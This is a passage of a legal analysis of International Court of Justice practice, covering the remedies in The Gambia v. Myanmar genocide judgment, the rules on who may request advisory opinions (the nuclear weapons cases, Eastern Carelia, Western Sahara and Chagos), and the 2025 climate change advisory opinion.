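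The majority's approach to missing evidence may help other claimants more than its ruling on intent. Because Myanmar controlled much of the relevant information and did not cooperate, the judges allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", though The Gambia still bore the burden of proof. A non-injured state usually has no evidence of its own. The Gambia relied on UN investigators, and the IIMM alone supplied 40 witness statements. A claimant without such a body to rely on would have had a much weaker case.

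### Cessation and guarantees of non-repetition

Cessation applies only to ongoing breaches. The 2017 operations were long over, so the Court directed this part of its order at Myanmar's continuing failures. Myanmar must pass legislation that gives full effect to the Convention, investigate everyone it can reasonably suspect of these crimes, and prosecute them if the evidence warrants it.

The ICJ has traditionally been reluctant to order assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig trace how its approach has changed in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In earlier cases, the judges presumed that a state would act in good faith and not repeat conduct they had declared wrongful. In practice, a claimant could overcome that presumption only if the respondent had openly defied the Court by repeatedly violating its provisional measures.

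In the Myanmar judgment, the Court did not use the presumption in its reasoning on the risk of repetition. It considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk that the breach would happen again. States had discussed this test in the General Assembly's legal committee while the responsibility articles were in draft, but the Court had never explicitly used it before. The judges inferred the risk from the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and from Myanmar's persistent denial that any harm had occurred. This reasoning makes guarantees easier to obtain where a breach is grave and the government responsible denies it, which helps a claimant who cares mainly about preventing the next disaster.

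But the judges refused The Gambia's most ambitious request, an order that Myanmar give citizenship to all Rohingya, most of whom are stateless. The Court considered this "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate. Judge Brant and Navanethem Pillay, The Gambia's judge ad hoc, criticised the refusal in a joint declaration. The Court's caution is understandable, because the order would have required Myanmar to change its basic law on citizenship. Myanmar must let the Rohingya return safely but need not make them citizens, although their lack of citizenship left them exposed in the first place.

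### Reparation for the victims

Reparation was the most doubtful part of The Gambia's claim. When the International Law Commission adopted Article 48(2)(b), it wrote in its commentary that the provision "involves a measure of progressive development", meaning that it was partly proposing new law and not just recording what states already accepted. States had made almost no use of the provision since then. Hofbauer and Janig find one arguable precedent, the Netherlands' submissions in an arbitration over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized. Myanmar pointed to this lack of practice in its written defence, and the 2022 ruling on standing had left the question of reparation open.

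The Court rejected Myanmar's objection and held that The Gambia, though not an injured state, could seek remedies for the Rohingya. It ordered restitution, with compensation where restitution proves impossible. The Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not injured.

Myanmar's argument about practice had some merit, since the Commission's own comment shows that Article 48(2)(b) was not simply existing law in 2001. But if only an injured state could claim reparation, there would often be nobody able to claim what the wrongdoer owed. The judges had used much the same practical argument in 2022 about the right to sue. The ruling's scope is less clear. A future respondent could argue that it concerns one treaty with an identifiable group of beneficiaries, and that a claim on behalf of humanity in general is different.

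Libnanews' *Rohingyas* reports that restitution includes requiring Myanmar to allow and facilitate the safe, voluntary and dignified return of the people it displaced, wherever they are now, and to help families reunite. Myanmar must also return or replace lost property, help find the missing and identify the dead, and provide rehabilitation for people with physical or mental injuries. Any compensation goes to the Rohingya as a group and to its members, not to The Gambia. The Court has not yet fixed an amount and did not create a procedure for individual survivors to apply.

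Moffett (2026) writes in *Repairing a Genocide* that no earlier reparation scheme had explicitly based eligibility on a state's commission of genocide. He also warns that turning the order into real redress will be difficult. Reparation is for damage already done, so if a state brings a case in time to prevent a catastrophe, the remedies that matter are provisional measures, cessation and guarantees.

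### Seven years, and a government that disagrees

The Gambia waited seven years and eight days for its judgment. The dispute over jurisdiction and standing took the first two years and eight months. The two governments then exchanged written arguments until December 2024, and Myanmar obtained two extensions. Eleven other states joined the case to argue about the meaning of the Convention. The hearings took place in January 2026, and the judges deliberated for almost ten months. Genocide cases involve an unusual amount of evidence, so another claim might go faster, but a respondent has plenty of opportunities to delay.

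Myanmar has two years to report to the Court on the restitution it has carried out and, where that falls short, on the amount and form of compensation. It does not have to complete the returns or pay anyone by then. The Court will hear both governments before it decides the remaining issues, so survivors of the 2017 operations will probably not know what compensation to expect until late 2028 at the earliest.

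The day after the judgment, Khine Khine Soe, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's President Min Aung Hlaing, called it "unfair" and stressed that six of the fifteen judges had disagreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing commanded the armed forces in 2017, so he may bear responsibility for the crimes the Court has ordered his government to investigate. It is difficult to imagine such an investigation happening while he is in power.

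Even a willing government would struggle to carry out the judgment now. Myanmar is in a civil war, and in Rakhine its military is fighting the Arakan Army, an armed group that wants autonomy for Rakhine and is itself accused of attacking the Rohingya. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees are in Bangladesh, and the government obliged to let them return safely does not control all the fighting in Rakhine.

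The judgment is final and binding, but according to Africanews' *Myanmar rejects ICJ Rohingya genocide ruling as 'unfair'* (2026), the Court can enforce it only by reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council. China has a veto there and has kept up relations with Myanmar's rulers. It is too early to say whether Myanmar will ignore the whole judgment, since the reporting period has only just begun. The Gambia does have an official finding of genocide and a list of specific duties, which other governments can use when deciding on sanctions, aid or recognition.

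### Who speaks for the Rohingya

Because only states can be parties, the Rohingya had no right to be heard in a case about their own destruction. The Gambia included several Rohingya activists in its official delegation. One of them, Nay San Lwin, later called the judgment a "first victory" and warned that without international support it would remain only a declaration. But the activists attended at The Gambia's invitation, and The Gambia decided which remedies to request and how to argue for them.

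This was perhaps tolerable while the question was whether Myanmar had committed genocide, because The Gambia and the Rohingya wanted the same answer. Their interests may diverge once the question is who gets what. Some survivors may prefer money to a return they consider unsafe, and others may put land, citizenship or the search for missing relatives first. Just Security's *Rohingya Justice Inching Forward*, written after the 2022 ruling, predicted that representation would become a significant issue again if the case reached this stage. *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai 2026) raises the issue about the compensation phase now beginning.

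According to Verfassungsblog (2026), The Gambia's final submissions included a request for compensation for the alleged violations of the 2020 order, with a further phase of the case only if the two governments could not agree on the sum. The governments could therefore have settled the amount without any formal role for the people receiving it.

A formal role for the victims would also raise problems. The Rohingya have several political organisations and at least two rival armed groups, and refugees in crowded camps have few ways to choose among them. The European Court of Human Rights checks whether an association genuinely represents the people at risk before letting it sue over climate change. The ICJ did not apply such a test to The Gambia, and it would presumably not apply one to a government that sued on behalf of a much larger and vaguer group, such as everyone a dangerous technology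 might harm.

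## Who may ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and about what

A government that wants an advisory opinion from the ICJ must first win a vote in a UN body that is allowed to request one, whereas The Gambia could sue Myanmar without anyone's permission.

### The bodies that may ask

Article 65 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court give an opinion "on any legal question" if the UN Charter gives the body asking the authority to do so. Article 96 of the Charter grants that authority in two ways. Its first paragraph allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask about any legal question. Its second paragraph allows the General Assembly to authorise other UN organs and specialised agencies, but they may ask only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". (Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are separate organisations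 with their own founding treaties and a formal link to the UN.)

According to the International Court of Justice's press release *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024), the bodies that may request an opinion are the General Assembly, the Security Council, two other UN organs, one subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, one related organisation and 15 specialised agencies. The General Assembly has requested about 60% of all opinions, according to *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, an undated guide. The Security Council has asked only once, in 1970, about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. The Court answered that South Africa had to leave, five years after it had dismissed the lawsuit by Ethiopia and Liberia over the same territory.

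An agency can safely ask about its own treaties. The International Labour Organization, for example, asked about the right to strike under its Convention No. 87, as ICJ President Iwasawa (2025) mentioned in *Speech of HE Mr Iwasawa Yuji*.

No single state can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, however badly the matter affects it. The UN Secretary-General cannot ask for one either, although he forwards the General Assembly's requests to the Court. As Secretary-General in 1992, Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the General Assembly authorise him to request opinions, but it never did. Campaign groups also cannot ask, so they can only try to persuade governments to support a request.

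### Why the World Health Organization got no answer

Two requests about nuclear weapons, which the Court dealt with on the same day in 1996, illustrate how these limits work. The World Health Organization (WHO) made the first in 1993, asking whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution, given the effects on health and the environment.

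The International Court of Justice explained in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that an agency's request for an opinion must meet three conditions: the agency must be authorised to make it, the question must be legal, and the question must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. WHO clearly had authorisation. The judges also accepted that the question was legal, because answering it would require them to identify states' obligations and assess the use of nuclear weapons against them. A legal question can have political aspects, although some states had objected that this one was essentially political. WHO's request failed the third condition, and the Court refused by eleven votes to three to give the opinion.

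The judges agreed that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and take preventive measures. But WHO had asked whether using the weapons was lawful. A nuclear explosion has the same effects on health whether or not the attack was lawful, so WHO's work did not depend on the answer.

WHO had tried to connect the legality of nuclear weapons to its work on health. Its resolution argued that no health service could cope with the use of even a single nuclear weapon, so prevention was the only adequate response, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that WHO could take only the preventive steps its constitution allowed. They pointed to a 1987 report for WHO in which the writers had declined to outline the political steps that might remove the nuclear threat.

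The judges also relied on the principle of speciality. States have general powers, but an international organisation has only those it needs for the particular purposes states gave it. Disarmament and the use of force are matters for the UN itself. If an agency could ask about the legality of any weapon that might affect its objectives, the limit in Article 96 would mean very little. The General Assembly had welcomed WHO's request in a resolution, but the judges took this as political support, which could not extend the agency's powers.

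The argument about treating the injured is convincing, but the one about prevention is less so, because a clear legal ban might make an attack less likely, and WHO has an obvious interest in that. The ruling still stands, so an agency with questions about a dangerous technology would be wise to ask only about its own functions and the treaties it administers.

### The General Assembly's question and the split answer

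In December 1994, while WHO's request was still pending, the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some states argued that the Assembly, like WHO, could ask only about matters within its activities. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found no need to settle that argument, because the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and specifically mentions disarmament and the development of international law. It did not matter that the Assembly could only make recommendations.

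The judges voted separately on each part of their answer:

- No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons (unanimous).
- No rule comprehensively prohibits it either (eleven to three).
- Any threat or use must comply with the Charter's rules on force and with humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought (unanimous).
- The threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not say whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake (seven to seven, with the President's casting vote).
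- States must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion (unanimous).

The seven judges who voted against the paragraph on self-defence disagreed with each other. Three of them had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, by contrast, thought nuclear weapons could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances. The United Nations' summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), quotes his complaint that the Court had discovered, after months of agonising, that there was no law on the supreme issue of the age. He would have preferred the Court to give no opinion.

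The majority did not agree on what the paragraph meant either. President Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote had carried it, insisted that nobody should take it as an opening for the lawful use of nuclear weapons. Judge Gilbert Guillaume, who had voted against it, argued that states remain free to act if the law has no rule on a question, so the Court had implicitly accepted nuclear deterrence. All fourteen judges wrote individual statements, as the journal article *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* notes, so each side had plenty to quote.

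### Asking about a technology that powerful states rely on

One part of the court's opinion on nuclear weapons should encourage anyone with a question about a new technology. The judges held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones, although most of that law is older than nuclear weapons. No state argued that nuclear weapons were too new for the law to cover, and the nuclear powers that took part accepted, or at least did not dispute, that it restricted them.

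The Court found no customary rule specifically banning the use of nuclear weapons. A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires it. The General Assembly had declared for decades, by large majorities, that using nuclear weapons was illegal. But the nuclear powers and their allies still adhered to deterrence, and the Court concluded that this was preventing a customary ban from emerging.

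Judge Shi Jiuyong objected that deterrence was a policy with no legal value in forming custom. He added that the states practising it were a small part of the international community and should not be given extra weight for being powerful. But custom grows out of what states do, and it is difficult to see how judges could find a customary ban on a weapon while ignoring the states that have it, even though his appeal to the equality of states is attractive. A government that relies on a technology can therefore hold back a customary ban by continuing to rely on it. This is a reason to ask the Court for an opinion early, although it may then find few specific rules to apply.

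The judges handled the facts a little awkwardly. Some states had warned that such an abstract question would lead to speculation. The Court replied that it would not have to write "scenarios" or evaluate disputed technical and strategic information. But later in the opinion it said that it lacked "sufficient elements" to conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would break humanitarian law. It also complained that no state defending the limited use of small weapons had explained when such use would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate.

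So the Court was willing to answer an abstract question, but the lack of facts made its answer less definite. The wording of the question probably did too. By asking about "any circumstance", the General Assembly made the judges consider the hardest case, on which they divided. They might have agreed on more if it had asked what precautions a nuclear power must take. The duty to negotiate suggests this, since the judges adopted it unanimously even though the General Assembly had not asked about it.

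### When the Court may decline

Under Article 65, the Court "may" give an opinion, so it has discretion to refuse even a request that meets all the conditions. It has long held, however, that only "compelling reasons" could justify such a refusal. The Court noted in 1996 that it had never refused a request on discretionary grounds, and it has not done so in any of the later cases discussed here. It turned down the WHO's request because it lacked jurisdiction, and never reached the question of discretion.

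The United States made most of the arguments for refusing to answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons. It called the question vague and abstract, said that other UN bodies were already dealing with the subject, and warned that an opinion would be of no practical help and might undermine progress on disarmament. A government that opposed a request about any other strategic technology would probably make similar arguments.

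The judges answered that an opinion advises the body that asked for it and does not settle a dispute, so it does not require a concrete dispute. The General Assembly can decide for itself whether the advice would be useful. States had made opposite predictions about how an opinion would affect the negotiations, and the Court had no evident way to choose between them. Some states also complained that the Court would have to make new law. The judges replied that they would only state existing law, even if they had to specify its scope and note its general direction. Thirteen of the fourteen judges voted to answer the request.

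### Eastern Carelia and the missing consent

The more serious objection is that a request for an opinion can be used to sue a state without its consent. This objection succeeded once, in 1923, before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor.

The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) declined to give an advisory opinion about Eastern Carelia, a Russian province next to Finland, because a reply would in substance have decided a dispute between the two countries. Russia and Finland had signed a peace treaty in 1920, and Russia had issued a declaration about the province's autonomy. The Council of the League of Nations could not use its dispute-settlement procedures without Russia's consent, so Finland suggested that it ask for an advisory opinion instead (Burton, 2019). The Council asked the Court whether the treaty and the declaration placed Russia under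 an obligation to Finland. Russia, which was neither a member of the League nor a party to the Court's Statute, refused to take part.

Russia's position would be rare today, because all UN members are parties to the ICJ's Statute and have at least accepted that the Court gives advisory opinions. Burton argues that the 1923 decision should allow the judges to refuse a request about a dispute between two states, but not require them to. The ICJ's practice since then fits this reading.

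In 1974 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara, then under Spanish administration, had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it, and what legal ties it had had with Morocco and Mauritania. According to the Court's summary of the case, Spain had just turned down Morocco's proposal to take the matter to the Court together, and it complained that the request was a way round its refusal. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the Court answered anyway, treating the request as one for guidance on what the General Assembly should do next about decolonisation. In addition, the disagreement with Morocco concerned rights at the time of colonisation, so an answer would not affect Spain's position as the administering power.

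The judges accepted, however, that lack of consent could be a compelling reason to refuse if a reply would circumvent the principle that a state need not submit its disputes to a court. One judge thought that the circumstances already justified a refusal, according to a declaration published by the International Court of Justice (1975).

In 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court about the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel did not consent, but the Court reasoned that it could still answer because the UN had its own long-standing responsibility for the issue, which made the question more than a matter between Israel and Palestine. In 2004 it concluded that the construction was illegal.

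The Chagos case was more difficult. The United Kingdom separated the Chagos islands in the Indian Ocean from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and later let the United States build a military base there. Mauritius wanted the islands back but could not sue over them at the ICJ, because the UK had not consented. It tried arbitration over a marine reserve around the islands, and in 2015 the arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction to decide who was sovereign. In 2017 Mauritius persuaded the General Assembly to ask the ICJ whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been lawfully completed.

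The UK objected that the question concerned a sovereignty dispute between two states. The headnote to the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos Archipelago* also lists objections about the complexity of the facts and the risk of reopening what the arbitrators had decided. In 2019 the judges answered that decolonisation was the General Assembly's concern. They found that the decolonisation process had not been lawfully completed and that the UK had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

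Judge Joan Donoghue dissented, finding compelling reasons to refuse the request because the opinion had the effect of circumventing the UK's lack of consent, according to an article on the same problem in Israel's case in JUSTICE, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers. It is hard to disagree with her about the effect, since the Court told the UK to leave territory that Mauritius claimed, which is roughly what Mauritius would have asked for in a lawsuit. Crespi Reghizzi (2021) writes that the Court's competence to give an opinion does not depend on consent, but that views still differ on whether a lack of consent can be a compelling reason to refuse.

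The Court has not abandoned the exception it left open in 1975, but the exception has become very difficult to use when the UN already deals with the subject. A question about what all states must do to prevent a worldwide danger would be easier to defend than the Chagos question, as long as it did not ask whether a particular state had broken the law.

### From the resolution to the opinion

The authorised body first adopts a resolution that contains the exact question. If that body is the General Assembly, the Secretary-General then sends the resolution to the International Court of Justice. The Court's guide *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) describes the next steps.

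The Court's registrar notifies all states entitled to appear, and the body that requested the opinion supplies a dossier of relevant documents. Within days the judges usually issue an order that names the states and international organisations likely to have useful information, and sets deadlines for their written statements. Others can apply to take part. The judges may then allow a second round, in which those that filed statements comment on one another's. All these papers are confidential at first, but the judges can publish them once the hearings open. A state may speak at any hearings even if it filed no written statement. The judges then deliberate and read out the opinion in public.

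Non-governmental organisations can submit written statements, but these do not become part of the case file. The Court keeps them in a designated place, where states may consult them and cite them like any other publication. People with first-hand experience can speak only if a government includes them in its delegation. In the hearings on nuclear weapons, Japan brought the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Marshall Islands brought Lijon Eknilang, a member of the local government of Rongelap Atoll.

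More states now take part in advisory proceedings. In the General Assembly's nuclear case, 28 states filed written statements. In the case on Israel's occupation, on which the Court gave its opinion in July 2024, 54 states took part in writing and 50 at the hearings, according to Iwasawa. That opinion came about nineteen months after the resolution requesting it, which is slow for an urgent danger but much faster than the seven years of The Gambia's case.

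### What a non-binding opinion is worth

Although an advisory opinion is not binding, the treaty or customary rules that the judges describe in it may be. A government that disregards an opinion can therefore argue that the Court got the law wrong, but it cannot ignore a binding rule just because the opinion is advisory.

*Why ICJ*, a page from the Vanuatu-led campaign that resulted in the 2025 climate opinion, says that advisory opinions carry "great legal weight and moral authority". The source is not neutral, but the Court's practice supports the claim about legal weight. The judges prepare opinions in the same way as judgments and rely on earlier opinions when they decide lawsuits. When they allowed The Gambia's lawsuit to proceed in 2022, they started from what the Court had said about the Genocide Convention in a 1951 advisory opinion. In 2024 they reaffirmed what the Court had said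 about Israeli settlements in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and the General Assembly cited both opinions when it sent its next question that December. The opinions have had much less practical effect, and Israel, for example, did not take down the wall after the 2004 opinion.

Another court went further in 2021. Mauritius had asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to draw its maritime boundary with the Maldives, which lie north of the Chagos islands. Mauritius had a coast there only if the Chagos islands belonged to it. The Maldives objected that the UK still claimed the islands, and that the chamber could not rule on the claim of a state absent from the case.

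The chamber rejected the objection. It accepted that the Chagos opinion was not binding, but treated the authority of the ICJ's determinations in it as a separate matter. The chamber thought that these determinations had legal effect and carried no less weight than those in a judgment, because the ICJ reaches both with the same rigour. It inferred that Mauritius was sovereign over the islands and regarded the UK's continuing claim as a mere assertion. The UK was therefore not a necessary party, and the chamber drew the boundary in 2023.

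Critics object that this nearly erases the difference between an opinion and a judgment. The ICJ had justified answering the General Assembly partly by saying that it was not settling a sovereignty dispute, yet two years later the chamber treated the ICJ's answer as having settled sovereignty. The UK had consented to neither case. In the chamber's defence, its judgment binds only Mauritius and the Maldives, and the UK had argued its side fully before the ICJ. It would also have been strange to draw no conclusion about sovereignty once the ICJ had found that the UK had unlawfully detached the islands from Mauritius. But if the chamber was right, Donoghue's objection was stronger than the majority admitted, because the opinion affected a dispute that the UK had refused to submit to any court.

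The chamber's reasoning suggests that other judges may treat an advisory opinion as settled law. That gives supporters more reason to request one, and states that fear an adverse opinion more reason to fight the resolution requesting it. In May 2025 the UK signed a treaty recognising Mauritius's sovereignty over the Chagos Islands while keeping the base on Diego Garcia under a long lease. British ministers gave the risk of further legal defeats as one of their reasons.

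## The 2025 climate opinion and what followed

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ told the General Assembly what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what they owe if they fail. All fourteen judges who took part voted for every part of the answer. Nearly every country contributes to climate change and none can stop it alone, so the judges had to work out how rules made for disputes between neighbours apply to it.

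### The campaign for an opinion

The campaign began in 2019 with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific, who formed Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change (PISFCC), according to Greenpeace's *World's highest court must hold states accountable on climate change*. The students lobbied their own governments first and later sought support beyond the region, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

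Vanuatu took up the idea and led a core group of 18 countries. The group debated the wording at length before showing a draft to the other UN members in November 2022, and several rounds of consultation followed. The final text had 132 co-sponsors, according to PISFCC's *UNGA Resolution*. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023, as resolution 77/276.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion* summarises speeches that show some real disagreement despite the consensus. The United States doubted that a judicial process would help diplomacy, especially with such a broad question. Iran was disappointed that the final text did not ask the Court to consider circumstances that excuse a state from acting. Saudi Arabia joined the consensus but said solutions should come through the existing climate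 agreements. None of them forced a vote. They would have lost one, given the number of co-sponsors, and the request accused no state. The European Union stressed that the resolution did not prejudge whether any state had broken the law.

### The two questions

The questions, as printed in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), begin by listing law for the judges to consider. The list includes the UN Charter, the two main human rights covenants, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, along with the duty of due diligence and the principle that states must prevent significant harm to the environment.

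Question (a) concerns states' obligations "to ensure the protection of the climate system and other parts of the environment" from human greenhouse gas emissions, for the benefit of states and of present and future generations. Question (b) concerns the legal consequences for states that "by their acts and omissions, have caused significant harm" to the climate system. It covers consequences with respect to other states, in particular small island states that are injured, specially affected or particularly vulnerable, and with respect to peoples and individuals, including those of future generations.

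The questions were carefully drafted. They mentioned due diligence and prevention, which made it harder for the judges to consider only the climate treaties, as some governments later argued they should. They also named no state, so no state could object, as the UK had over the Chagos islands, that the request was really a lawsuit against it. The judges unanimously agreed to answer, finding no compelling reason to refuse.

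### The proceedings

States and international organisations filed 91 written statements by the deadline, the most ever in advisory proceedings, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2024). The Court then received 62 sets of written comments on those statements and heard 96 states and 11 international organisations between 2 and 13 December 2024. Participants included Tuvalu, the Marshall Islands, China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Cynthia Houniuhi of Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change spoke as part of a joint delegation of Vanuatu and a regional organisation.

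A week before the hearings, the judges met past and present report authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They later treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. In the nuclear weapons case, the Court had said it lacked the facts for a definite answer, but in the climate case the IPCC had already assembled most of the facts the Court needed.

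Broad participation took time. The Court's President extended the deadlines three times, largely at the request of island and other developing states, which moved the final deadline back by almost seven months in total. The opinion came nearly 28 months after the resolution.

### A duty to prevent harm that everyone contributes to

The judges rejected an argument by a group of states that the climate treaties were a special regime that displaced the general rules of international law. They found no sign in the treaties that the parties had meant to exclude those rules, and some states had declared when they joined that the general law of state responsibility would continue to apply.

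Customary law therefore applies alongside the treaties and also binds states that never joined them or have left. Such a state may meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. This now matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

The main customary duty is much older than concern about the climate. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the United States complained about fumes drifting across the border from a smelter in Canada. The arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The ICJ later turned this into a general duty, under which a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory,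 or under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

*Trail Smelter* involved one plant, one border and damage that experts could trace. Greenhouse gases come from all over the world, and no single power station causes a particular drought. The judges nevertheless held that the duty covers the climate system. They reasoned that acts by many states and private actors can together create a risk of significant harm, even if it is hard to identify any one state's share. An activity that would be insignificant on its own can still contribute to that risk. States also have to cooperate, because none of them can remove such a risk alone.

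The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, including "where no harm has yet been caused". Whether a risk is serious enough depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together, and states must consider long-term risks too. An individual in Strasbourg has to show that harm to her personally is likely, whereas this test seems to cover an unlikely harm if it is grave enough. It is unclear how unlikely the harm could be, because the judges named no minimum probability. They did not need one, since they found that greenhouse gas emissions were already causing significant harm.

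### What due diligence requires

A state does not break this duty just because harm occurs. The standard is due diligence, so the question is whether the state did what it could reasonably be expected to do. The Court's account of due diligence in the text published by the United Nations is fairly detailed:

- A state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement to regulate the dangerous activity, and must be vigilant enough to make them work.
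- It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to assess the danger. A state without the resources to obtain or use such information may have an excuse, but a rich one does not.
- It must not wait for certainty. The judges adopted the view of the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".
- It must take account of current international standards, which can include non-binding ones and recommended technical practices.
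- It must assess the risks of particularly significant projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other states.

How much a state must do depends on its capabilities and on the evidence. If generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable, the standard becomes more demanding for every state. The judges called the standard "stringent" for the domestic measures that parties to the Paris Agreement must take, because the risks grow with every increment of warming.

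The Court applied similar reasoning to the national climate plans that the Paris Agreement requires. It held that parties have only limited discretion over what these plans contain, rejecting some governments' argument that the content was entirely up to them. Each party must do its utmost to ensure that its plan represents its highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A commitment can therefore be legally inadequate even if a state sets it for itself.

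### Private companies

Private companies cause many of these emissions, and states are not normally responsible for what they do. Several governments therefore argued that the companies' emissions could not be attributed to states.

The judges replied that the question does not arise, because states have their own duty to regulate private actors and are responsible if they fail to do so. A state can break the law by not passing the legislation needed to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction, even though these rules do not bind the companies themselves. Government support for an industry can also count against the state. The Court mentioned fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies as areas in which a failure to protect the climate system may be a wrongful act.

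The Court said that granting oil licences may be wrongful, but it did not ban them, and it stressed that emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself the wrongful act. A claimant has to show that a government did less to limit emissions than due diligence required. That is harder to prove than the emissions themselves, and governments will disagree about how much regulation was reasonable.

### Many contributors and uncertain causation

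Some participants said that the number of polluting states and victims made it difficult or even impossible to hold any one state responsible. The Court answered that science can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. An injured state may proceed separately against each state whose wrongful act has damaged the climate system, without having to sue them all. The Court cited its 2022 judgment on reparations between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where it had said that responsibility for an injury with several causes must sometimes be divided among those who caused it.

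The Court kept its usual test for causation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It rejected both the view of some participants that causation could never be proved for something as diffuse as climate change and the view of others that the Court should presume it. The judges thought the test was flexible enough for climate cases, although they admitted that the causal link is more tenuous than with local pollution.

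The test has two steps in a climate case. Suppose an island state loses a harbour wall to flooding and sues a large emitter. It must first show that climate change caused or contributed to the flood, which scientists can often help with. It must then show how far the damage is attributable to the respondent. This is harder because the wrongful act is the respondent's failure to regulate, not all of its emissions. The island state would presumably have to separate the emissions that proper regulation would have prevented from those that would have happened anyway. The Court gave no method for this and left it to be decided case by case. It added that a court may exceptionally award a lump sum on equitable grounds if the exact extent of the damage is uncertain.

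For claimants worried about the future, the most useful point is that they may not need to prove causation. The judges said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation matters when a claimant seeks reparation, but a claimant who only wants the respondent to start regulating properly does not have to show that the respondent caused any damage.

### Obligations owed to everyone, and the remedies

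The judges then considered who may complain. They held that all states have a common interest in protecting global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The obligations to protect the climate system, in particular the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, are therefore owed to all states (*erga omnes*). Those under the Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement are owed to all parties to the treaty concerned (*erga omnes partes*).

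Any state may therefore invoke a breach of the customary obligations, and any party to one of the treaties may invoke a breach of that treaty. The Court relied on Article 48 of the articles on state responsibility and on two earlier cases, Belgium v. Senegal and The Gambia v. Myanmar.

The Court allowed a non-injured state the same kinds of remedy that The Gambia later won against Myanmar: cessation, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation on behalf of others but not for itself. For climate change, and for any other danger that has not fully materialised, cessation and guarantees are more promising than reparation because, as the judges noted, both apply whether or not harm exists. The judges also explained that ending the breach might oblige a state to revoke laws and administrative measures, or to use all the means at its disposal to reduce its emissions. A non-injured state could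 therefore ask for a substantial change of policy without proving what damage the old policy had done.

### Objections to the opinion

Saudi Arabia still argues that climate obligations exist only in the three main climate treaties: the Framework Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. It objects that the Court has used a general duty to add to what governments negotiated over decades. This would be persuasive if the treaties had been meant as a complete code, but the judges found no such intention, and the duty to prevent cross-border harm existed long before the first climate treaty. The judges also reduced the conflict by holding that a state that complies with the treaties has probably, for the most part, complied with customary law.

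Another complaint is that the opinion is too abstract. The judges repeatedly left issues to be assessed *in concreto*, meaning on the facts of a particular case. Although question (b) had singled out small island states, they declined to determine specific consequences for particular injured states or groups of states. They also held that the rules on responsibility do not vary with the category of injured state. In their defence, an advisory opinion is poorly suited to deciding what particular states owe each other. No state was a respondent, and findings against named states would have revived the problem of consent. The request had also asked about legal consequences in general.

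That defence works less well for the question of timing. Participants disagreed about when states' obligations to protect the climate began. The date matters a great deal to countries that industrialised early, because much of their emissions predate the climate treaties. The judges treated the question as one for individual cases, outside the scope of the opinion. Part of the answer surely does depend on the state concerned. But an advisory opinion can address when governments in general should have known about the danger, and doing so would have helped states estimate roughly how large their exposure is.

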